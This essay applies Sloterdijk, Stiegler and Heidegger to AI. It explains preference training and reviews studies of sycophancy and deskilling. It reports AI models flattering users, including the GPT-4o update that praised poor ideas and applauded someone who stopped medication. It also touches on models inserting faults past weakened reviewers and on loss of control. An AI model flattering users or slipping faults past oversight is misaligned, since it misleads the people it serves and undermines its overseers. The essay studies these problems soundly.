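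Sloterdijk saw reading as a late episode in a much longer history of domestication. He thought that when people settled in houses, they domesticated themselves along with their animals. He took this idea from Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who concludes from his contemporaries' small houses that they have turned the wolf into a dog and themselves into man's best domestic animal. Sloterdijk distinguished taming from breeding, which works by selection over generations. Since biotechnology might make such selection deliberate, he called for a code to govern it. Several critics took this as a plea for eugenics, and in the quarrel that followed he accused the philosopher Jürgen Habermas of organising the attack on him.

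A chatbot does not breed anyone, so only Sloterdijk's account of taming is relevant here. Pavanini, in *Digital individuation and the occlusion of the protentional system*, finds the constitutive view of technics in both Sloterdijk and Stiegler. On that view, asking a model for advice every day would help to shape the person who asks. But Sloterdijk's lecture also starts from the fear that people will run wild, so calling a chatbot a tamer is not in itself a criticism. If its answer persuades a furious man to wait a day before sending an email, it has restrained him as humanists hoped books would. It is still an open question who decides how a chatbot tames people and for what purpose.

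### The model and its users

When critics say that AI safety domesticates, they may mean the model or the people who use it. Sloterdijk and Nietzsche write about people taming people. Stiegler also writes about people, but the herds of consumers he describes are not docile, and he expects them to become furious as their drives come loose. *The problem of alignment* is mainly about the model, since it describes alignment as a set of norms laid over a statistical system. It adds that users adapt as well, for instance by learning to phrase questions in ways that suit the machine. (Carrière worries less about taming than about confusing what machines produce with thought.)

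Domesticating a model doesn't imply domesticating its users' desires, although living with the model may well change their habits. If a model refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour, hardly any user's desires become narrower. A refusal may even make someone wait or look elsewhere, which Stiegler would not regard as a threat to desire. His argument applies better to training for helpfulness. A model that writes a complete letter of condolence satisfies the user's request at once, whereas questions about the person who died would postpone the satisfaction and leave the user something to do.

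### How preference training works

Preference training usually starts with a model that has already learned to continue text and has practised on examples of good answers. Once developers have collected people's choices between pairs of answers, they train a second model, called the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. The usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*A − *r*B)

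The sigmoid function turns any number *x* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*x*). Here *x* is the difference between two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. If one answer scores 2 points higher, it predicts that people will choose that answer about 88% of the time. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, because the differences would stay the same.

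Developers then tune the original model to produce answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, tuning may produce strange text that scores well but that people don't like. A number called beta sets the weight of the penalty. Raising it keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits how much tuning can improve the score. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but make the same trade-off.

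Anthropic replaced many of the human choices with a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train the reward model. In the 2022 version, people still judged helpfulness, while the model judged harmlessness.

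A constitution can require more candour than most raters would reward. It also shifts influence from many raters to the few people who write it, and the model that applies it has habits from its own training.

### How a majority becomes near uniformity

Suppose a woman asks a model whether her short story is ready to send to a magazine. The model could answer that the story is wonderful and ready, or that the ending does not work yet. It starts out equally likely to give either answer, and 70% of raters prefer the flattering one.

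To predict that share, the reward model's two scores must differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If *p* is the probability that the tuned model flatters her, its expected reward rises in proportion to *p*, and the penalty grows as *p* moves away from one half. The best balance is where ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) equals that difference divided by beta, so the odds of flattery are 7/3 raised to the power 1/beta.

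With beta at 1, the model flatters her 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred flattery. This rises to 84% at a beta of 0.5 and 97% at 0.25. At 0.25, only about 3% of answers are candid, although 30% of raters preferred candour.

The result doesn't depend on why the raters disagreed. Three in ten might always want candour, or everyone might want it three times in ten, when they have time to revise. Either way, the reward model is trained on the same 70% preference for flattery, and the result is the same near uniformity. Repeating the training has a similar effect. If developers keep beta at 1 but start each new round from the last tuned model, using the same choices, the share of flattering answers rises from 70% to 84% and then to 93%.

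In practice, a model has countless possible answers and training seldom reaches the exact balance, but there is still evidence of the effect. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from American opinion surveys to language models. One OpenAI model trained with human feedback gave more than 99% of its probability to approval of President Biden, at a time when the public was divided. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that preference training made a model's answers much less varied than training on examples alone, though the model also handled unfamiliar requests better.

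### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised poor ideas and applauded a person who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Users had liked the new version in trials. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

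Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings is about as close as training comes to what Stiegler feared, because the ratings measure satisfaction at the moment of use. But users complained, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. This suggests that many people did not want the flattery once they noticed it, though milder flattery might have drawn no complaints.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the old model, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. These users were attached to one object and refused the newer product, which is the opposite of the consumer infidelity that Stiegler describes. Their attachment to the old model could be called desire, although they may have missed only its approval. Catherine Malabou, whom Ross quotes, is unsure that attachments to machines are bad. She notes that people in Japan can marry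 their sexual avatars and asks, "Is it really a loss?"

### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, about 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

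Political opinions can shift in a similar way. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Talking with a model that agreed with them made participants' views more extreme and more certain. The model's one-sided facts caused most of this change, while people enjoyed the conversations because the model validated them. Participants regarded the agreeable model as unbiased.

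In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths studied how this could happen without any false statement. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" when the rule is that the numbers increase. If a helper offers 8, 10, 12, the example is correct, but it fits both rules and only makes the guesser more confident. In their experiment with 557 people, an ordinary language model hindered discovery about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People given unbiased examples of the true rule discovered it five times as often.

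These results suggest that people can give high ratings to responses that make their judgement worse, which is a serious problem for any method that learns from ratings. But Cheng and colleagues asked people what they would do about a quarrel and did not observe whether they apologised. The experiments mostly recorded changes during or soon after a conversation. Friends who always take a person's side may have much the same effect, but a chatbot can do so at any hour and for far more people.

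### Narrower opinions and styles

If many people write with the same model, their writing may become more alike. Padmakumar and He tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) by asking people to write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. Only the tuned model made the essays more similar. The similarity came mainly from text the model contributed. The passages people wrote themselves were about as varied as they were without it, which suggests that the model affected the essays more than it affected the writers.

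Other researchers have found effects on the writers as well. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues studied 1,506 people, some of whom wrote with an assistant whose suggestions either praised or criticised social media. These participants' essays shifted towards the assistant's position, and so did their answers to a later survey. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha studied 118 people in India and the United States for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). The Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they had suggestions from a model.

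Some changes seem to outlast the use of the model. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, examined several hundred thousand academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. In a much smaller study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over a week, some of them with ChatGPT. The students who used it lost their advantage in creativity when the researchers took it away, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the other students.

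Shared words are weak evidence about desire. People pick up expressions from television and from each other without changing what they want, and a model may have written the scripts for some of the talks. The student study is more worrying because the similarity persisted in unaided work, but it had so few participants that it needs repeating.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner, describes how these effects might reinforce one another. A model learns beliefs from what people write and repeats them to its users. The users become more confident in those beliefs, and later models are trained on what they write next. Over time people could lose diversity of opinion and settle on false beliefs.

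The mechanism depends on counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 100 villagers each have a slight, independent reason to think that a well is safe. When each villager asks a model trained on their messages, the answer is that the well is probably safe. If they all treat this answer as new, independent evidence, the whole village becomes more confident without anyone having tested the water. The next model is then trained on these more confident messages. Qiu and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a group can become certain of something false if people and the AI trust one another enough.

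They tested the hypothesis with simulated users and with records of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT models. The range of ideas in the conversations fell abruptly after the release of some new model versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but other factors could also explain it. The users shared their conversations in exchange for free access, and different people may have joined over time. A new version also gives different answers, so people may ask different follow-up questions even if their beliefs have not changed. An experiment that followed the same people while varying the models they used would provide better evidence.

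### Replies from alignment research

Safety researchers treat sycophancy as a failure of training and were studying it well before OpenAI's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, found it in five AI assistants. It also found that, in the human choices used for training, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The critic and the safety researcher therefore agree on much of the diagnosis. But OpenAI released a sycophantic model a year and a half later without a test for the problem, so this research did not protect users.

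Anthropic's current constitution says that reliance on Claude is acceptable where a person would endorse it on reflection. A busy manager may be glad never to write meeting notes again, but a student who wants to write well may not be glad that a program writes her essays. This is close to Stiegler's distinction between desire and drive, without its psychoanalytic basis. A model trained on such a document may not follow it, and a company that earns money from frequent use has a reason not to check too carefully.

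Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to preserve disagreement directly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. In the case of the woman with the short story, a model could give her the range of reasonable opinions, including the praise and the doubt about the ending. It could let her choose how candid it should be. Or it could give different answers in the same proportions as people do, so that about three writers in ten would hear the doubt about the ending.

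Each has a drawback. A range of opinions is useful on questions of taste but may mislead on questions of fact. Matching the proportions preserves diversity across a population but leaves the candour each writer receives to chance. Letting a writer choose the level of candour respects her wishes, but a company could use a record of her choices for the kind of profiling Stiegler criticised.

The narrowing in the worked example also has a technical remedy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the narrowing to the penalty used in training, which usually controls both how closely the model keeps to its starting point and how varied its answers are. The paper separates the two controls so that developers can pursue higher rewards without losing as much variety.

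A follower of Stiegler could accept all this and still object that a model which reproduces people's present disagreements does nothing to help them want something new. That is true of a model that only matches the proportions in which people already hold their views. But a model that presents a range of opinions makes readers more likely to meet views they would never have looked for, and they may come to care about them.

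### Changed answers or changed desire

Strong evidence shows that preference training narrows a model's answers, and there is an arithmetical reason for this. Good evidence shows that flattering answers change people's judgements for a short time, and weaker evidence suggests that they alter how people write without help. None of this is evidence that desire has turned into drive. People who say they were right in a quarrel after reading a flattering answer have changed their opinion, but they may still want the friendship as much as before.

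To tell drive from desire, researchers need to separate what people choose from what they care about. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested one way in 1971, when he distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An addict may crave a drug and wish he did not. If people used a model more and more while wishing they used it less, their use would be closer to drive than to desire.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, bears more directly on this question. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, the researchers varied how strongly a model sought a personal relationship with its users over repeated conversations. Models that sought one moderately produced the most attachment, and extensive use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health. The trials show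 that a developer's design choices can affect attachment, which matters more for desire than a change of vocabulary does. But the researchers deliberately varied how strongly the models sought a relationship, so the result doesn't show that ordinary preference training has the same effect.

Researchers could test this more directly with short story writers, giving some a flattering model for six months and others a candid one, then taking the models away. If the only effect was that the first group sent out weaker stories, the model would have misled them about their work. If they also stopped revising and no longer cared whether the ending worked, it would have changed what they wanted. The experiments so far do not distinguish between these results.

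## Whether automation takes away human knowledge

Stiegler calls the loss of a human skill to a machine proletarianisation. For example, someone who lets a model write her condolence letters may forget how to write to her friends, even if she cares about them as much as ever. Researchers can test this more easily than his claims about desire, because they can take the machine away and see what people can still do.

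### From King Thamus to the factory

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as a remedy for forgetting. Thamus answers that writing will instead make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks and stop exercising their memories. He adds that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so will think they know things they don't. Plato's word for the remedy is *pharmakon*, which can also mean poison. *The Pharmacological Significance of Mechanical Intelligence and Artificial Stupidity* (Mróz, 2019) describes AI as the newest form of writing in this sense.

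Thamus was partly right, since few people can now recite an epic from memory. But we know his argument only because Plato wrote it down. Stiegler accepts both points. He thinks knowledge always depends on objects outside the body, so he cares about whether people take it back in afterwards, as a student does when she reads a proof in Euclid and can then prove the theorem herself. In proletarianisation, people operate the object without taking the knowledge back in.

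In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx described how industrial machines take over the worker's skill and strength, leaving the worker to watch over the machine and prevent interruptions. Marx defines proletarians as people who own no means of production and have to sell their labour, while Stiegler defines them as people who have lost their knowledge. Stiegler's definition therefore includes a well-paid analyst who follows software she cannot explain, but excludes a poor farmer who knows his soil.

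Stiegler describes three losses of knowledge, one in each of the last three centuries. In the nineteenth, machine tools took over workers' movements, and workers lost *savoir-faire*, the knowledge of how to make things. In the twentieth, television and marketing supplied ready-made habits, and people lost *savoir-vivre*, the knowledge of how to live. In the twenty-first, he thinks, people are losing the ability to theorise. He cites a 2008 article in which Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, claimed that scientists with enough data no longer needed theories.

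When automation takes away one craft, workers may have to learn another. The economic historian James Bessen found that weavers in the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, needed months of practice to become fully productive on power looms.

For AI, the claim implies that people who hand a task to a model will become worse at doing it alone and at judging whether the model did it well. They may lose the skill or never acquire it.

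### Pupils and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on whether pupils who use AI fail to acquire skills. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. Giving hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm.

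The pupils who had received hints did not do clearly better in the exam than those without AI, although their practice scores had more than doubled. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, pupils who used AI, even high achievers, were also too optimistic about what they had learned, as Thamus would have expected. But the study covered only one school, and the exam came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show what the pupils knew a year later.

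Adults who already know a good deal can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from an Anthropic research programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The gap in scores was about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large, but with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

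The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, which suggests that thinking about the errors mattered more than typing the code.

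How people used the assistant seems to have mattered too. Seven participants asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Four let it write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their code, and they were both the slowest group and the worst, at 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. People who ask about concepts may simply be better learners. (Shen and Tamkin had trouble even keeping a group away from AI: in an early pilot on another recruitment site, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.)

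*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, a pattern in practice records that may indicate reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement. This association did not appear among users who had reached two elite contests that require people to work without AI. One explanation is that such contests select people who practise with AI and exclude those who let it replace practice. It is also possible that programmers turned to AI because they were improving slowly.

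### Doctors who had AI and then did without it

Critics usually cite a study of colonoscopy as evidence that automation makes people lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using software that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

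Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Even when they used the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. They may have lost more skill than the software made up for, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas.

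A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last period hardly differed from the first. The inexperienced doctors did better while using the software, but their skill without it neither improved nor declined.

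The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. Doctors may therefore have become worse only at spotting small growths. The Norwegians also had months to get used to working without the software, whereas the Poles switched between working with it and without it. The Norwegian trial should count for more because it was planned in advance and followed each doctor for longer, although three of its seven beginners did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is weak. Sánchez (2026) already treated the Polish result only as a signal that more research was needed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that does not include the Norwegian trial among its main studies.

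### Essays and delegated judgement

The study that got the most press attention is weaker evidence than any of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or unaided. The signals that indicate communication between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not quote correctly from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

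We would expect people to forget sentences they did not write. Weaker brain signals during a task suggest that they were doing less work, which is different from losing the ability to do it. Kosmyna and colleagues asked some participants to swap conditions in a final session, but only 18 people took part. Critics have objected to the small sample and to the analysis of the brain recordings, and the study first appeared without peer review.

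Judgement is harder to test than essay writing because there is often no correct answer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, used a model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for cases where Claude might distort what users believed, valued or did, for example by writing an entire message to a partner that the user apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more frequent when people discussed relationships and became more common over time. Users tended to rate these conversations highly, as they do flattering answers.

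One in a thousand is a small share, but a very large number of people use chatbots. The records show people handing over decisions, but not whether they lose the ability to make them, which Stiegler also predicts. A man who asks Claude what to say to his wife may have been capable of deciding for himself, or may never have been good at it. To find out whether his judgement has declined, researchers would have to observe him over time, including when he had no access to the model.

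### When AI helps people learn

AI can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-tutor group. ChatGPT had written the hints beforehand, so participants could not ask it to solve the next problem for them. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly reports that AI mentoring can help students manage their own study if the system is not allowed to give them answers.

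A more capable model is not necessarily a better teacher. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 is much better at reasoning than its predecessor. Both models are old, so this is only weak evidence about current ones.

These results count against the claim that handing knowledge to a machine always destroys it, a claim Stiegler did not make. The Turkish experiment comes close to testing his actual view, because the same underlying model harmed learning in one design and largely avoided the harm in another. The designs differed in how much of the work they left to the pupils.

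### Skills worth losing

Many skills have disappeared without much regret. One participant in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), a study of how developers use AI, brought up calculators, which took over long division and freed people to do other mathematics. Many of the developers said AI helped them learn new techniques faster, though they also worried about gaps in their knowledge. The trade may be a good one if someone who no longer writes routine code gets better at designing whole systems.

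The comparison with calculators depends on their reliability. A calculator hardly ever gets a sum wrong, so its user only has to notice when she has pressed the wrong key, and a rough mental estimate is enough for that. A language model can produce a plausible program with a fault nobody has seen before. Finding the fault takes much of the knowledge needed to write the program, which the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had failed to acquire. A new skill makes up for the old one only if it includes a way to catch such faults.

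As models make fewer mistakes, the argument for keeping the old skills weakens but doesn't disappear. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was so good. It later brought the lessons back, partly because an enemy might jam the signal.

### Losses across a generation

Stiegler was writing about whole societies over centuries, which no experiment lasting an hour or a few months can cover. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people but show what they did with AI, not what they learned, so better data on AI use would not be enough. Neither source can currently show whether AI is reducing learning across a population, and the paper does not claim that AI is doing so.

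A society can also lose a skill without anyone becoming less skilled. Suppose junior programmers stop learning to find faults because AI finds most of them, while senior programmers stay as good as ever. Tests of the senior programmers would show no decline, but when they retired thirty years later, nobody could replace them. The Norwegian trial is reassuring about experienced doctors, but it could not have detected this kind of loss. Medical schools and companies could look for it by giving each year's trainees the same test without AI and comparing the results over ten years.

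The loss of *savoir-vivre* is harder to test, since people disagree about what knowing how to live means. Anderson's version of the claim about theory looks doubtful. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods did, without giving biologists a theory of how proteins fold. Biologists still want one, and they still check important predictions in the laboratory. But Stiegler could reply that future biologists may be content with the predictions alone.

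### Who can still check the work

The loss of knowledge matters for AI safety even to someone who doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Raters who choose between a model's answers, engineers who review its code, and doctors who decide whether to follow its advice all need to be able to tell good work from bad. If they learned to do this by doing the work themselves, and AI now does that work for them, relying on AI gradually weakens the supervision meant to keep it safe. Shen and Tamkin make this argument about software, and their result on finding faults supports it.

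A better model can leave people no safer if its reviewers lose their skill. Suppose a model writes 1,000 changes to a program each month, 50 of which contain a serious fault. Reviewers who catch 70% of the faults let 15 through. The next model makes only 20 serious faults, but the reviewers are out of practice and catch only 25%, so they again let 15 through. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast reviewers' skills decline. Reviewers who rarely see a fault are also poorly prepared to notice one that a model has inserted on purpose.

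Ferrara (2025), in *The machines never stop*, connects Stiegler's idea with the European Union's AI Act, which is meant to ensure that people can control high-risk systems and check their results. A law can put a person in charge of a system without making that person competent. Ferrara thinks the ability to check AI should not belong only to a minority. He describes dependence as a slippery slope, on which trust and use increase each other. He concedes that moderate, controlled use may improve people's thinking, but considers it hard to achieve in practice. The Turkish experiment suggests that such use is possible at least in a classroom, because the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

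People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, and the argument is weakest where it assumes otherwise. Anyone can check the solution to a sudoku, and a program either passes a test or fails it. Safety researchers try to extend this advantage through "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people check other AI systems, for instance by pointing out flaws in an answer. A person may follow such a criticism even if she could never have found the flaw. But if two models give conflicting assessments, she still has to decide which one to believe.

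Doctors already find it hard to judge AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to recognise much of its good advice. In other studies he reviews, wrong advice misled doctors even when they had been trained in how AI works. These results show that putting a qualified person in charge doesn't guarantee good supervision. They don't prove that AI had reduced the doctors' skill, since the doctors may have been no better at judging this kind of advice before.

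Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a simulator with much of the automation turned off. Their hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed, the tasks that matter most when supervising automation. Regulators encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand regularly. At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to check that staff are still looking. An AI company could similarly plant known faults in the code its models write, to measure what share its reviewers catch and whether that share is falling.

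## Two ideas of danger and the charge that AI safety seeks mastery

A company that plants faults in its models' code tests for failures that everyone would recognise as failures. Heidegger feared something that such a test would miss, because it could happen while everything worked. AI safety researchers mostly fear death, catastrophe or a permanent loss of control over AI, and they treat human extinction as about the worst possible outcome. Heidegger wrote when hydrogen bombs had already made extinction conceivable, and he thought the danger he feared was worse than extinction.

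### Heidegger's danger and the hydrogen bomb

In December 1949 Heidegger gave four lectures to the Club of Bremen under the title "Insight Into That Which Is". Babich discusses one of them, "The Danger", in *Constellating Technology*. Heidegger returned to the subject in *The Question Concerning Technology*. He uses "revealing" to mean the way things show themselves to people. The danger is that enframing, which reveals everything as something to order and use, drives out every other way of revealing.

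Heidegger's danger can arise even when no machine has failed and nobody is hurt. A forestry surveyor can measure a wood in cubic metres of timber all week and walk in it on Sundays without meeting it. But she may come to see the walk as recovery time that keeps her fit for work, and the beauty of the wood as an amenity that raises house prices. She has met the danger if she can no longer imagine what else a walk or a wood might be.

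Heidegger compared this danger with the bomb in his *Memorial Address* of 30 October 1955. The American chemist Wendell Stanley had recently predicted that chemists would soon be able to build and alter living substance at will. Heidegger thought the explosion of a hydrogen bomb meant little compared with this attack on human nature. He added that "precisely if the hydrogen bombs do not explode" and humanity survives, an uncanny change will come over the world (as translated in *Nuclear Echoes*, Seeburger 2025).

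Heidegger feared that people might come to accept calculative thinking as the only kind. Someone who works out the cheapest way to dam a river is thinking calculatively, while someone who asks what it means to treat the river as a store of power is thinking meditatively. He believed that meditative thinking is part of human nature, so people who gave it up would have given up their own nature.

This explains much of his ranking. A bomb kills people, but the loss of meditative thinking would change what it is to be a person. Everybody fears the bomb, whereas the other danger may look like progress. Heidegger also thought the bomb was a symptom, and disarmament would not remove its cause. In the Bremen lectures he said that people stare at what an atomic explosion might do and overlook what has already happened to make such a weapon possible.

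Nuclear weapons can shape a society even if they are never used. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), Thomson reports that the federal government spends ten billion dollars a year on nuclear weapons research and development in New Mexico, more than the state's operating budget.

Seeburger compares Heidegger with the philosopher Karl Jaspers, whose 1958 book on the atom bomb set the danger that the bomb would end human life beside the danger that totalitarian rule would end any life worth living. This comparison is more familiar, and many people would agree that some conditions are as bad as death. But Jaspers had in mind a regime with prisons and secret police, whose victims would know what they had lost, while the people in Heidegger's example might be free, healthy and content.

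### Whether the ranking survives extinction

If everyone dies, no human way of revealing is left, whether calculative or meditative. Heidegger's view of human beings makes this objection harder to escape. In a note to *The Turning* (Heidegger, 1962), the last of the Bremen lectures, the English translator explains that the human essence is a dwelling in openness, through language and thinking, in which Being can be preserved. Extinction would kill the people and end that dwelling, destroying everything Heidegger wanted to protect from enframing.

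Extinction also rules out the recovery Heidegger hoped for. He liked to quote Hölderlin's line that where danger is, the saving power also grows. The New Atlantis' *Understanding Heidegger on Technology* explains that he thought people might escape technology's hold by perceiving its danger, without rejecting technology. Extinction would leave no one to perceive the danger, whereas a society that has forgotten how to think meditatively could still learn again from an old book or a child.

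A defender could reply that some losses are worse than death. A woman might rather die than suffer brain damage that left her cheerful but unable to recognise her family. The comparison could help Heidegger if people had lost meditative thinking completely and permanently, but even then, someone who thinks only in calculations might love her children and enjoy her breakfast, and it is hard to see why she would be better off dead.

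The ranking is easier to defend as a claim about which danger people are more likely to meet, or to ignore. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance that calculative thinking drives out every other kind, but an 80% chance that people later recover. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the danger Heidegger describes is more likely to cause a permanent loss, even though extinction would be worse. Heidegger would have seen this calculation as an example of the problem. But he did call one danger greater than the other, and anyone who does that has to explain in what way it is greater.

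The two ideas of danger also overlap more than they seem to. Nick Bostrom's standard definition of an existential risk includes both human extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. If people permanently lost the ability to think in more than one way, that might qualify. AI safety lacks a method for noticing such a loss while it is happening, and Heidegger has something to add on this point.

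Heidegger's ranking leads to a problem that is clear from his own remarks in Bremen. He said there that mechanised agriculture was "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps. He had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and the sentence has appalled many readers since its publication. But the reasoning behind it does not depend on his politics. If how things are revealed matters most, a harvest and a mass murder can look alike, because in both, people treat what they handle as stock. Any account of danger therefore needs to consider the killing separately.

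### The mastery charge

Heidegger thought that attempts to control technology belong to the problem. In *The Question Concerning Technology* he observes that people who regard technology as a means want to get it in hand, and that their will to master it grows more urgent as it threatens to slip from their control. Jaspers wrote in a similar spirit, in a passage that Seeburger quotes, that people seek salvation through a "technological overcoming of technology". Both were writing long before AI safety existed, but a later reader can turn the thought into an argument against it:

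1. Enframing demands that everything be orderable.
2. AI safety demands that AI and the future be controllable.
3. So AI safety extends enframing.
4. The danger is enframing itself, so AI safety cannot avert it.

The first premise is Heidegger's description of the modern age, and the argument can borrow it. But the premise is about demanding that everything be orderable, so controlling one thing does not prove enframing. A shepherd who builds a fold for her sheep puts them in order without demanding that the hills, her evenings and her children also be orderable. Heidegger himself distinguished the old peasant's care for his field from industrial farming, although both involve planning and keeping out pests.

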